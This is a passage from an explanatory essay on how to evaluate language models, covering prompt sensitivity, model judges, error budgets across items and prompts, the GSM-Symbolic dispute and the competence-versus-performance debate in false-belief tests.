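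Llama 2's answers did not reliably differ between the neutral stories and those implying that the speaker knew. Its near-perfect score on the original test may therefore reflect a general tendency to answer that the speaker did not know. On that test, Llama 2 scored higher than people, who scored higher than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was better than Llama 2 at using the details of a story.

Another reviewer thought GPT-4's non-committal answer was reasonable. The example in the first version was a story about Uncle Tom and an apple pie, and the expected answer was that he did not know what kind of pie it was. The reviewer suggested that Tom might have known and assumed his hosts remembered that he disliked apple pie. Strachan and colleagues replied that people averaged only 78 percent on this story, compared with 92 percent on the one about the curtains, and they replaced the example in the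 paper.

A clearer example doesn't make the apple pie story a better test item. One remedy would be to score each story against the spread of people's answers, so that a model loses fewer points for answering "unclear" when people also disagree.

### Marking by rule or by model

Large evaluations often use a program to mark answers, and the program can reject correct ones. Suppose the answer key lists "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". A program that counts shared words would give this half credit. If one prompt leads the model to write numerals and another to write words, the model's score will change even though its answers mean the same thing. The marking rule then makes the model appear sensitive to the prompt.

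To see how much this matters, Hua and colleagues gave models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and marked the results both by fixed rules and with a *model judge*. This is a second language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches. For each pair of templates, they ranked the tested models by score and computed Spearman's rank correlation,

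ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones average 0. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8.

On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the average correlation for four open-weight models from 2024 rose from 0.31 with the fixed rule to 0.92 with the judge. The fixed rule here compared the probabilities of the answer options rather than matching text, and it is close to the method that worked best for Hu and Levy.

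The templates probably explain the difference. In one, the model is supposed to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, while another numbers the options and ends with "Response:". A model about to write "I have chosen" may give every option a low probability as the next piece of text, so comparing those probabilities reveals little about its answer. Gemma 2 (2024) scored between 25 and 90 percent across the templates when scored by probability. When scored by the judge, it averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of only half a point. Reading probabilities therefore works well when the scored text is what the model would naturally write next, as when a base model finishes a sentence, but it can fail badly when the prompt calls for a different kind of reply.

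Text matching caused a similar but smaller problem on questions about long stories, where using the judge instead raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On mathematics problems, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method because the marking program could recognise equivalent expressions, so a careful rule can be as stable as a judge.

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark answers by hand for 50 questions from each of six test sets, with each question asked using all 12 templates. On 73 percent of the questions, the 12 answers were either all correct or all incorrect. This was true of only 52 percent of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Some prompt sensitivity therefore remains even with human marking, but it largely cancels out in the average scores.

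### Judges have prompts too

A model judge's written instructions can also be reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judging models five versions of the same instructions. For example, the models judged whether a response was understandable under one version, and whether it was clear and easy to comprehend under another. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

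Running one prompt five times at a temperature near 0 gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by judge and task, though the paper's text gives 0.24. Ten people using the same wordings reached 0.80. The wordings may not be perfect paraphrases, since "clear and easy to comprehend" arguably sets a higher bar than "understandable". But this can't explain most of the judges' disagreement, because the people agreed much more. Random variation can reduce agreement just as much as rewording, since repeating a single prompt at temperature 0.7 gave a kappa of only 0.39.

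These results weaken the case for model judges but do not overturn Hua and colleagues' finding. Their judge had the narrower task of checking whether a reply matched a known answer. The closest task in the newer study was to rate correctness against a known answer from 1 to 5. Kappa on that task ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B (2025). A 4 in place of a 5 counted as a disagreement, although it might not change a yes-or-no verdict. Hua and colleagues also tried a second judging model and got almost the same scores, but they did not test paraphrases of the judge's instructions.

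Rewording the judge's prompt can also change which model ranks first. On one set of factual questions, the four models changed rank in 43 percent of comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o (2024) ranked anywhere from first to third. With only 100 answers per task, such reversals are likely if the models are nearly equal. The ranking never changed on one set of everyday conversations.

Judges agree more closely with human raters when their verdicts are combined across several prompts. On three sets of responses that people had also rated, the judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.42 to 0.49 with the default prompts, and at 0.54 or 0.55 when averaged over five prompts. Subasic and colleagues got correlations of up to 0.63 by using only verdicts that the judges reached with more than half of the prompts, but some of that gain may come from leaving out the hardest cases.

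Having people mark a sample of replies can show whether a difference between prompts comes from the model or from the scoring. The markers should see replies from every prompt without knowing which prompt produced them. If the difference disappears, the automatic scoring caused it; otherwise, the model's answers changed. The sample has to include replies that the scoring program marked right as well as those it marked wrong.

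People don't always agree on the marking either. In Hua and colleagues' check, the judge's agreement with the students was 0.92 overall on a similar kappa scale, but only 0.67 on questions about long stories. The students agreed with one another at 0.69 on those questions, so a better judge could hardly have scored much higher.

Markers who compare replies with an answer key also can't tell whether the key is right. Checking the key requires people's own answers to the test, as with the apple pie story.

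## How many prompts and items a result needs

Even with perfect marking, a score depends on which items and prompts the researcher chose and on chance in the model's replies. Another researcher who made equally sensible choices would get a somewhat different score. Researchers can estimate how large this variation is and whether adding items, prompts or repeated runs would reduce it most.

### Adding up the sources of error

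Suppose a score is an average over N items, V prompts and R runs of each combination. *Generalizability theory*, a branch of psychometrics, writes the variance of such an average as a sum. For one model at a fixed temperature, the main terms are

Var(score) = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item × prompt)/(N·V) + σ²(run)/(N·V·R).

The first term is large when some items are much harder for the model than others. The second is large when changing the prompt raises or lowers the whole score. The third covers prompts that help on some items and hurt on others, and the last covers chance differences between identical runs. The square root of the sum is the *standard error*, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score. The prompt term is not divided by N, nor the item term by V, so adding items can't make up for relying on a single prompt,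 nor adding prompts for having few items.

As an example, take a model that gets 75 percent right on 40 items, which is what GPT-4 (June 2023) scored on Kosinski's 40 tasks. Assume that its accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 8 points. (This figure is made up for the example.) When answers are either right or wrong and the accuracy is p, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p), here 0.1875. With one prompt, the standard error is

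√(0.1875/40 + 0.08²) = √(0.0047 + 0.0064) ≈ 0.105,

or 10.5 points. With ten prompts, the second term falls to 0.00064 and the standard error to 7.3 points. The table gives the standard error, in points, for other combinations.

| Items | 1 prompt | 10 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 160 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 640 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

With 40 items, going from ten prompts to a hundred barely reduces the standard error. Using 160 items with the same ten prompts would reduce it from 7.3 to 4.3 points.

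The example slightly overstates the standard error because it treats the whole 0.1875 as lasting differences between items. Some of it comes from chance or from a particular prompt suiting a particular item, and that part averages out over prompts. If that part were half of the total, the standard error with 40 items and ten prompts would be about 5.7 points. The item term matters only if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the 40 items, as anyone making a claim about theory of mind does.

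The items have to be different enough to count separately. Moghaddam and Honey based each accuracy figure on 320 answers to only 16 stories. GPT-4 scored about 79 percent with the plain prompt. The standard error of that score is somewhere between 2.3 points, if all 320 answers were independent, and about 10 points, if GPT-4 always gave the same answer to the same story and there were in effect only 16 answers.

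### Which source is largest

The term that matters most differs between real tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the terms for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Differences between questions within a category accounted for 72.2 percent of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving prompts accounted for 2.7 percent. Average accuracy under four prompts ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. In a safety test that used other language models as judges, the choice of judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent.

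Messing recommends a small pilot study that runs the same items under several prompts, to find where the variation comes from before spending the rest of the budget. On MMLU, the resulting plan was to use new questions first and add prompts only when the questions ran out. Asking every question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as this plan did for the same number of answers.

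*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses a programming test to estimate how far repeated runs can reduce the standard error. Depending on the model, between 59 and 95 percent of the variance in scores came from differences between problems that persisted across runs. At 59 percent, even endless repetition would cut the standard error by only about 23 percent, and at 95 percent by less than 3 percent. Close agreement between runs can also be misleading. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out, it supports conclusions only about the one prompt and model tested.

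Error bars that leave out variation between prompts become more misleading as a test gets more items. In the example above, a researcher who used one prompt with 640 items and counted only the variation between items would report a standard error of 1.7 points instead of the correct 8.2. Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology.

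Messing requires the prompts in this calculation to keep the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. Chain-of-thought prompts therefore form a separate condition with its own score. Averaging that score with scores from prompts for an immediate answer would hide the difference that Moghaddam and Honey set out to measure.

### Average, best and worst scores

A researcher who has tried many prompts must decide which score to report. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. The average across prompts estimates how well a model does on a request worded in an ordinary way, and they recommend it for presenting a new model. The best score estimates what the model can do with a prompt chosen to suit it, which matters to a developer building a product around one fixed prompt. The worst score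 is relevant to people who will word their own requests and may choose a bad wording.

A model's best score and its average can differ widely. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B (both 2023) tied for the highest best score among 16 models, at 74 percent, but Falcon averaged 17 percent and Vicuna 15 percent. The best score is useful for judging whether a model can ever do the task, and the average for judging whether it usually does.

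Chance tends to raise the best score among several prompts and lower the worst, but it doesn't bias the average. Suppose 20 prompts are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 75 percent, and each is tried once on 40 items. If every answer were an independent draw, the best prompt would score about 87 percent on average and the worst about 62. The 25-point gap would be due entirely to chance. Real answers to the same items are not independent, so the gap would usually be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of prompts. Researchers who report a best score should also report how many prompts they tried.

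Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, show that the best-scoring prompt can change with the sample of questions. They compared 20 prompts on five samples, using three small open-weight models and two test sets. With 200 questions per sample, the prompt that won most often came first in only 20 to 60 percent of the samples. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, each sample had a different winner. Clearly bad prompts did badly every time, so the instability was mainly among the good ones.

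Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt on one set of items and measuring its score on another. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) use percentiles instead of the highest and lowest scores. They take the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user with no prompting experience might get. Unlike the maximum, the 95th percentile doesn't keep rising just because someone tries more prompts.

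### Three methods for testing many prompts

The first large studies of prompt sensitivity tested models that are now several years old, so their figures are mostly of historical interest, though their methods are still useful.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting. Their program, FormatSpread, starts from a description of the parts of a prompt, such as the label "Passage", the colon after it, the line break and the capital letters. It changes these parts to generate alternative formats but keeps the words. It then uses half of its budget to search for the most accurate format and half to search for the least accurate. At each step it tries one format on a small batch of items and updates its estimate of that format's accuracy. Promising formats get more of the later batches, so few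 batches go to formats with middling accuracy.

The *spread* is the best accuracy minus the worst across prompt formats. With ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B (2023) was 76. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B (2023) from 4 to 83 percent. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a maximum of 56. Fixed scoring rules may account for part of these spreads, since Hua and colleagues found that such rules can make a model look more sensitive to the prompt than it is.

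The spread between the highest and lowest scores is larger than the standard deviation, so confusing the two would greatly exaggerate the error in a typical result. Among ten draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about three standard deviations apart. A spread of 7.5 points over ten formats therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. With that value in place of 8, the standard error for 40 items is 7.3 points with one prompt and 6.9 with ten. For a typical task in this study, extra formats would have made a 40-item test only slightly more precise, but for the most sensitive tasks, using one format would have been badly misleading.

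Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write new versions of each task's instructions in three ways: by rephrasing the original, by describing the task and then writing instructions for it, and by writing instructions from the description and some examples. A person checked every version and accepted 90 percent for one collection of tasks and 84 percent for another. That left about 240 versions per task in the first collection and about 175 in the second, and each model answered 100 items with each version.

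In 21 of the 25 tasks, performance differed reliably between instructions. The same edit could help one model and hurt another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large (2022) by 28 points on average but raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46. A comparison that uses only one wording may therefore favour whichever model that wording suits.

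Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that others can skip checking paraphrases by hand, because leaving in the faulty ones hardly affected how the models ranked. They paraphrased short instructions, such as a request for a rhyme. Their advice doesn't apply to rewording the stories in a psychological test, because a small slip in a false-belief story can change what a character knows and therefore the correct answer.

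Running hundreds of prompts on every item is expensive. PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the results from a small part of the full table of prompts and items:

1. Choose a small share of the prompt–item pairs, so that each prompt and each item comes up about equally often, and run only those.
2. Fit a model in which the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))), where θ describes how good the prompt is and β how hard the item is.
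3. Use the fitted values to predict the missing answers.
4. Combine observed and predicted answers into a score for each prompt, put the scores in order, and read off the median or any other percentile.

The method works because each answer gives information about both a prompt and an item. If a prompt got only hard items, the fitted model would adjust for their difficulty, which a simple average would not. Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate performance percentiles across 100 prompts on MMLU using about as many answers as it takes to run two prompts in full, although the extreme percentiles needed more data than the median.

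In this formula, a better prompt raises the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every item. It has no term for prompts that help with some items and hurt with others, so it could mislead where these differences are large. Researchers also seldom need it for a psychological test, because forty stories with ten prompts make only 400 answers, and they can collect them all.

### How often rewording changes an answer

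Newer studies reword the questions themselves. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini (2024) write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known test sets. They gave the original and all five paraphrases to 34 models and took the most probable answer each time, so random sampling did not affect the results. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of the questions, depending on the test set. It gave three or four different answers to only 2 to 6 percent.

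Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored lower and only one scored higher. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original wording in training. Faulty paraphrases could also lower scores, because a good model will usually do worse on a question that has lost its meaning. Nobody checked these paraphrases by hand, and the instructions for writing them were to avoid negations, which could change the meaning of a question that asks which option is *not* true.

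The order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on all six test sets. A few paraphrases may therefore be enough to tell which of two clearly different models is better, but establishing that a model gets 75 percent right takes more. Likewise, in generalizability theory, a prompt that lowers every model's score equally adds error to each score but not to the ranking.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), and some got about 24 percent right on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing. Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79).

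People also change some of their answers when a question changes, so a model's inconsistency should be compared with theirs. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 150 people in the United States both the original and the reworded items of three questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They compared the consistency of 17 models under rewording with that of these people and found it acceptable. The models were considerably less consistent when the answer options appeared in reverse order. Few studies of reasoning tests include a human comparison, which would show whether a paraphrase changes people's answers too.

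### Many prompts for one psychological experiment

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, built a tool called CognitivEval that does the rewording automatically. GPT-4o writes three versions of the instructions, and the program combines each with ten formats made by Sclar and colleagues' method, which gives 30 prompts. De Langis and colleagues used them to run five classic experiments on attention and memory with six open-weight models from 2024, none of which reasoned before answering.

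In one of these, the *flanker task*, the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. The models were nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response, but got about 40 to 60 percent right when those letters called for the other response. People get about 93 to 96 percent right. In a card-sorting game with a hidden rule that changes without warning, the models averaged 27 to 44 percent and people 70 to 80 percent. These averages cover 30 prompts, so one unlucky wording can't explain the gap between models and people.

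Comparisons between models were less reliable. In 16 percent of cases where either Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B led by at least 10 points with one prompt, the other led by at least 10 points with a different prompt. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the flanker task had only 32 items. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error of a score on that many items is about 9 points. The 30 prompts also contain only three wordings of the instructions. If wording matters more than punctuation, averaging over the 30 prompts is much closer to averaging over three prompts than over 30 different ones.

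Prompt sensitivity is easier to judge next to the effect that a test is supposed to measure. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, put both into one design. They told 13 small open-weight models to answer personality questionnaires as one of five invented people. The answers should depend on which person the model is playing. Schwager and colleagues also used five equivalent versions of each of four things that shouldn't matter: the wording of the person's description, the instructions, the wording of the item, and the symbols for the answer options (1 to 5, or A to E, for example). They ran every combination and worked out how much of the variation in the answers each component explained. Their main measure is

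artifact share = A / (A + P),

where A is the variation explained by the four components that shouldn't matter and P is the variation explained by the person. A share above 50 percent means that harmless changes to the prompt moved the answers more than a change of personality did. This happened for a substantial share of the items, even in models with 14 billion parameters. The instructions and the option symbols usually had more effect than the wording of the item, so a study that only paraphrased its items would have missed most of the problem.

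Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may have contained too little information about the traits in the questionnaires. If so, P would be small and the artifact share large, even for a model only moderately sensitive to the prompt.

The same design would suit a false-belief test. A model's answers should depend on whether the character sees the object move, and not on details such as the instructions, the order of the options or the names. Trott and colleagues' stories came close to this design, since they varied both what the character saw and the verb at the end. If the option labels affected a model's answers more than the character's knowledge did, its score would be weak evidence of how it reasons about beliefs, however many items the test had.

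### GSM-Symbolic

The dispute over GSM-Symbolic shows how much can depend on counting items correctly. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, making 5,000 new problems that need the same steps as the originals. They reported that 25 models did worse on the new problems and concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

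*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of the open-weight models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The 50 versions of a template tend to be easy or hard together, so the 5,000 problems are not independent. Długosz and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and used it to test whether the new versions are harder than the original after accounting for those differences between templates. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the model 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random with repeats allowed. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 language models.

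That count of eight is not corrected for testing 20 models. At the usual 5 percent threshold, one of the 20 would on average appear significant even if no model's accuracy had really changed, so eight is more than chance would normally produce. The other 12 models' accuracy may also have changed. Each model's score on the originals comes from only 100 problems, and at 80 percent accuracy such a score has a standard error of 4 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

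All the models answered the same problems, so if the new versions happened to be harder for a reason unrelated to reasoning, every model would tend to do worse. A drop in model after model therefore may not make up for the weakness in the 2024 conclusion that few of the drops are significant individually.

Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new problems tend to be larger than in the originals, although the 2024 paper had said that their range did not increase significantly. After they allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The original comparison therefore mixed new wording with harder arithmetic. This doesn't prove that large numbers caused those four drops, because an estimate can also lose significance by becoming less precise.

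They also gave the eight models four other prompts, two with reworded example solutions and two that asked for a short Python program. In five models, the change wasn't significant with any of the four. For Phi-2 (2023), the change remained with both reworded prompts and disappeared when the model wrote code, which suggests that Phi-2 could set up the problems but struggled with the calculations. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B (both 2024), Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues may therefore have been right about some models, but their general conclusion went beyond the evidence.

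The most striking result in the 2024 paper came from a different change, adding a remark irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4o (2024)'s score fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent, and some models' scores fell by up to 65 points. An informal rerun in 2026 tested GPT-4o again, along with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released these problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 similar ones for the rerun. The first results showed much the same drop as in 2024.

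They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each of the 945 remarks was truly irrelevant, and it accepted only 117. One rejected remark was that the items had cost less last month, which a solver might reasonably take into account. An accepted one was about a discount for orders larger than the one in the problem. On the accepted problems, the three models scored only 0 to 2 points lower with the remark than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the original drop may therefore have come from models using information that a careful reader could also think relevant, as in the transparent-bag story.

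The filter is also limited because a language model chose the problems, and the remarks that one model labels irrelevant probably have little effect on other models' answers. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36 percent of the problems instead of 12, and the drop still could not be distinguished from zero. But the two judges agreed only weakly, and both were language models. Giving the problems to people would be a better way to separate misleading remarks from merely irrelevant ones.

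### What to report

A reader can judge how far a result generalises if the report of it includes:

- the model's name, version and date, its temperature or reasoning setting, and the full text of every prompt;
- the number of separate stories or templates as well as the number of questions, and any items that the researcher tried and dropped;
- the number of prompts, who wrote and checked them, and what they keep the same;
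- the number of runs, and whether each began a new conversation;
- the average score, with a standard error that covers both items and prompts;
- the best and worst scores across prompts, and a fresh set of items for any prompt chosen because it did well;
- the scoring rule, and how it compares with hand marking on a sample of replies from every prompt;
- for a comparison between models or conditions, the difference on the same items and prompts, with its own standard error;
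- people's answers to the same items, including the reworded and altered ones.

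## What a failure or a success shows about ability

People can agree on a model's score and still disagree about what it can do. Some critics treat one revealing failure as proof that the model lacks an ability, while some defenders think one good success is enough to show that it has the ability.

### One success or one failure

In July 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reminded other users of GPT-3 (2020): "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed, Gwern had nearly always found another prompt or setting that worked. Gwern's essay *GPT 3* compares testing the model to giving a child an IQ test, since a child who is afraid of the psychologist may do badly but is unlikely to do well by accident. Gwern therefore considers it important "whether any prompt works". For example, OpenAI had reported a score below chance on a test of word meanings in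 context, but better prompts raised GPT-3's score above 70 percent.

Gwern's rule assumes that a model is unlikely to give a correct answer without the relevant knowledge. That is reasonable for a long translation but not for a question about whether John will look in the basket or the box. A model that guesses randomly between two places will get at least one of ten prompts right 99.9 percent of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰). The prompt or the person who selects the replies may also supply what the model lacks. Gwern read three to five of GPT-3's poems to find one worth showing. Selecting replies this way in a reasoning test would credit the model with the reader's judgement.

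Failures on many different prompts can make it very improbable that a model has an ability. Gwern correctly notes that they can't strictly prove the model lacks it, since nobody can try every prompt, but someone who always asks for one more prompt is defending a claim that no result could refute.

Ullman gives rare failures much more weight. A machine might correctly answer 100 multiplications such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fail on 213 × 261. It would score over 99 percent, yet Ullman would not say it had learned to multiply. It may have memorised a table of small products, whereas a general method would also work on larger numbers. Ullman applies the same reasoning to GPT-3.5's errors on altered false-belief stories.

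The failure on 213 × 261 is informative because the two explanations predict different results for that problem. They predict the same result for 3 × 7, so even a hundred successes on problems like it would not show which explanation is right. A failure is not informative just because it is an outlier. If the machine got 213 × 261 right and 3 × 7 wrong, that would also be a single odd failure, but nobody would conclude that the machine was using a table of small products.

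Ullman's argument fails if a machine can have a general method and still make mistakes. A person who knows long multiplication may still miss the correct product, say 55,593, without a pen. The wrong answer can help show whether they know the method, since 55,583 looks like a slip in one digit and 12 does not. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a similar case in small networks that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers who examined one network's internals found that it had already formed a general method while it was still getting new sums wrong. Memorised answers were interfering, and its accuracy improved once further training removed them.

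A model may also work in a way that falls between looking up answers in a table and applying a general method. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers in 2025 found that language models do arithmetic with many small rules, each suited to a narrow pattern of numbers. Such a model can solve some sums it has never seen and fail on others, so the question of whether it "can add" may have no yes-or-no answer.

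### Where Sally will look first

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how that ability shows in behaviour under particular conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while an anxious student may be competent but perform badly.

Psychologists have argued for decades about why young children fail the false-belief task. Most three-year-olds say that Sally will look where the object really is. Westra (2016) explains in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* that some researchers take this to mean that the children lack the concept of belief, while others blame the task's demands on attention and self-control. Bloom and German (2000) note that a child must remember both places and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look.

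Siegal and Beattie (1991) tested that last point by adding one word. They asked where the character would look *first*, and three-year-olds did significantly better, scoring above chance. Yazdi, German and colleagues repeated the experiment with 194 three- and four-year-olds in Iran (*Competence and performance in belief-desire reasoning across two cultures*, 2006). In one story, Maryam thinks her kitten is in the kitchen, but it is in the bathroom. Of the 45 three-year-olds who heard the usual question, 36 got both of their stories wrong. Across both ages, children averaged 0.68 correct answers out of two with the usual question and 1.32 with "look first".

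Yazdi and colleagues varied the order of the places, so if the new question had led children to always choose the place they heard first, the children would have averaged only one correct answer out of two.

The two explanations of children's errors also predict different effects of age. If three-year-olds lack the concept of belief, a clearer question should help mainly the older children, who are about to acquire the concept. If the usual question hides an ability they already have, a clearer one should help at every age. Yazdi and colleagues found no reliable difference between age groups in how much the clearer question helped. This fits the second explanation, but the study had about 48 children for each combination of age and question, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

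Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a language model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. This gives researchers something definite to measure, but the probabilities also depend on the prompt. In the false-belief stories, they changed when the last sentence said "goes to get" instead of "thinks". The probabilities are therefore better seen as performance under fewer demands than as a direct measure of competence.

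### When to excuse a failure

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction unevenly. When a person fails a test, psychologists ask whether something other than a missing ability caused the failure. When a language model fails, researchers usually conclude that it lacks the ability, but when it succeeds, they ask whether it passed without having the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this an *anthropocentric bias*, meaning that researchers judge models by human standards without justifying those standards.

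Examples of researchers discounting successes are easy to find. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that high scores on standard tests are a poor measure of general competence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how critics have used the distinction between performance and competence to dismiss language models as a source of evidence about human language. But Millière and Rathkopf don't count how often researchers make each kind of argument. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites an observation that researchers often ignore the distinction, taking good scores as proof of competence and bad scores as proof of its absence. In the dispute over rearranged alphabets, Webb and colleagues did what Millière and Rathkopf ask for by attributing GPT-4's failures to trouble with counting.

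If every failure could be excused, nobody could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Ullman makes a version of this point about the story in which a friend tells Sam what is in the bag. One could imagine that GPT-3.5 answers as if Sam has forgotten the friend's words or stopped believing them, but Ullman finds it simpler to conclude that small changes to the story make the model fail. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend attributing some mental states to language models in *Deflating Deflationism*, but they also accept that an excuse has to explain the failure better than a lack of ability would, and that a bad enough pattern of errors is strong evidence against the ability.

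One example is miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, with no direct access to the letters, so the error resembles poor eyesight more than poor counting. If this explanation is right, the model should do better when spaces separate the letters, which can be tested.

Another example is a riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash. The surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models still gave this answer when the story said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with people who say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah. The comparison shows that a person or model can make such an error despite having the relevant knowledge, but not that these models have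 it. A first step in testing whether they do would be to ask them who died in the crash.

An excuse for a model's failure is useful if it predicts which change to the test will help and the researcher drops it when that change doesn't help. For example, Pi and colleagues dropped one excuse for GPT-4 when explaining transparency to the model did not raise its score.

Millière and Rathkopf give an example of a failure that was not due to a lack of ability. An experimental model called Huginn can repeat its internal computation more or fewer times before choosing a word. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. It preferred "jars" with few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", with more. Only the number of repetitions changed, so the error came from too little computation.

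### Equal conditions for people and models

Comparing a model with people can mislead if the people get help that the model does not. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute about sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The dogs that the boy whom the teachers know feeds are hungry." Each verb has to agree with its own noun, so the teachers "know", the boy "feeds", and the dogs "are" hungry. A 2022 study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did.

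Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts to give them comparable preparation, the models did as well as the participants or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the participants had faced.

The original comparison therefore doesn't show that language models can't handle nested grammar. The examples may have taught the models something besides what the task was, but the people's training may have done the same for them. A fuller experiment would test people and models with and without preparation, and measure how much each gained.

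Unequal conditions can also favour the models, as when Moghaddam and Honey's human participants had to answer from memory. Even identical text places different demands on people and models, because remembering a long story is hard for people and counting letters is hard for many models.

### How much five failures should count

Suppose that a model with an ability fails a typical prompt 30 percent of the time, and a model without it fails 90 percent of the time. (These figures are made up for the example.) By Bayes' rule,

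odds of inability after the test = odds before the test × P(result if unable) / P(result if able).

A single failure multiplies the odds of inability by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Someone who thought ability and inability equally likely should now put the probability of inability at 75 percent. Five independent failures multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises that probability to 99.6 percent. Even someone who began 90 percent sure that the model had the ability should then put the odds at 27 to 1 that it doesn't.

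A success favours ability by 0.7/0.1 = 7 to 1, so it counts for more than a failure, which favours inability by 3 to 1. But one success and four failures together still favour inability by about 12 to 1 (3⁴/7), whereas under Gwern's rule the one success would be enough to show ability. The result changes if a model without the ability almost never succeeds, as on a hard open-ended question. If such a model succeeds only once in a thousand tries, one success and four failures favour ability by about 6 to 1. Gwern's rule is therefore a good approximation when lucky answers are very rare.

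The same calculation works for Ullman's multiplying machine. A machine with only a table is as likely to get small products right as one with a general method, so a hundred of those successes leave the odds unchanged. Suppose a machine with a general method would still get 213 × 261 wrong 20 percent of the time, while a machine with only a table would always get it wrong. One failure then favours the table by 5 to 1. That is stronger evidence than all the successes together, but a careful researcher would still try a few more large products.

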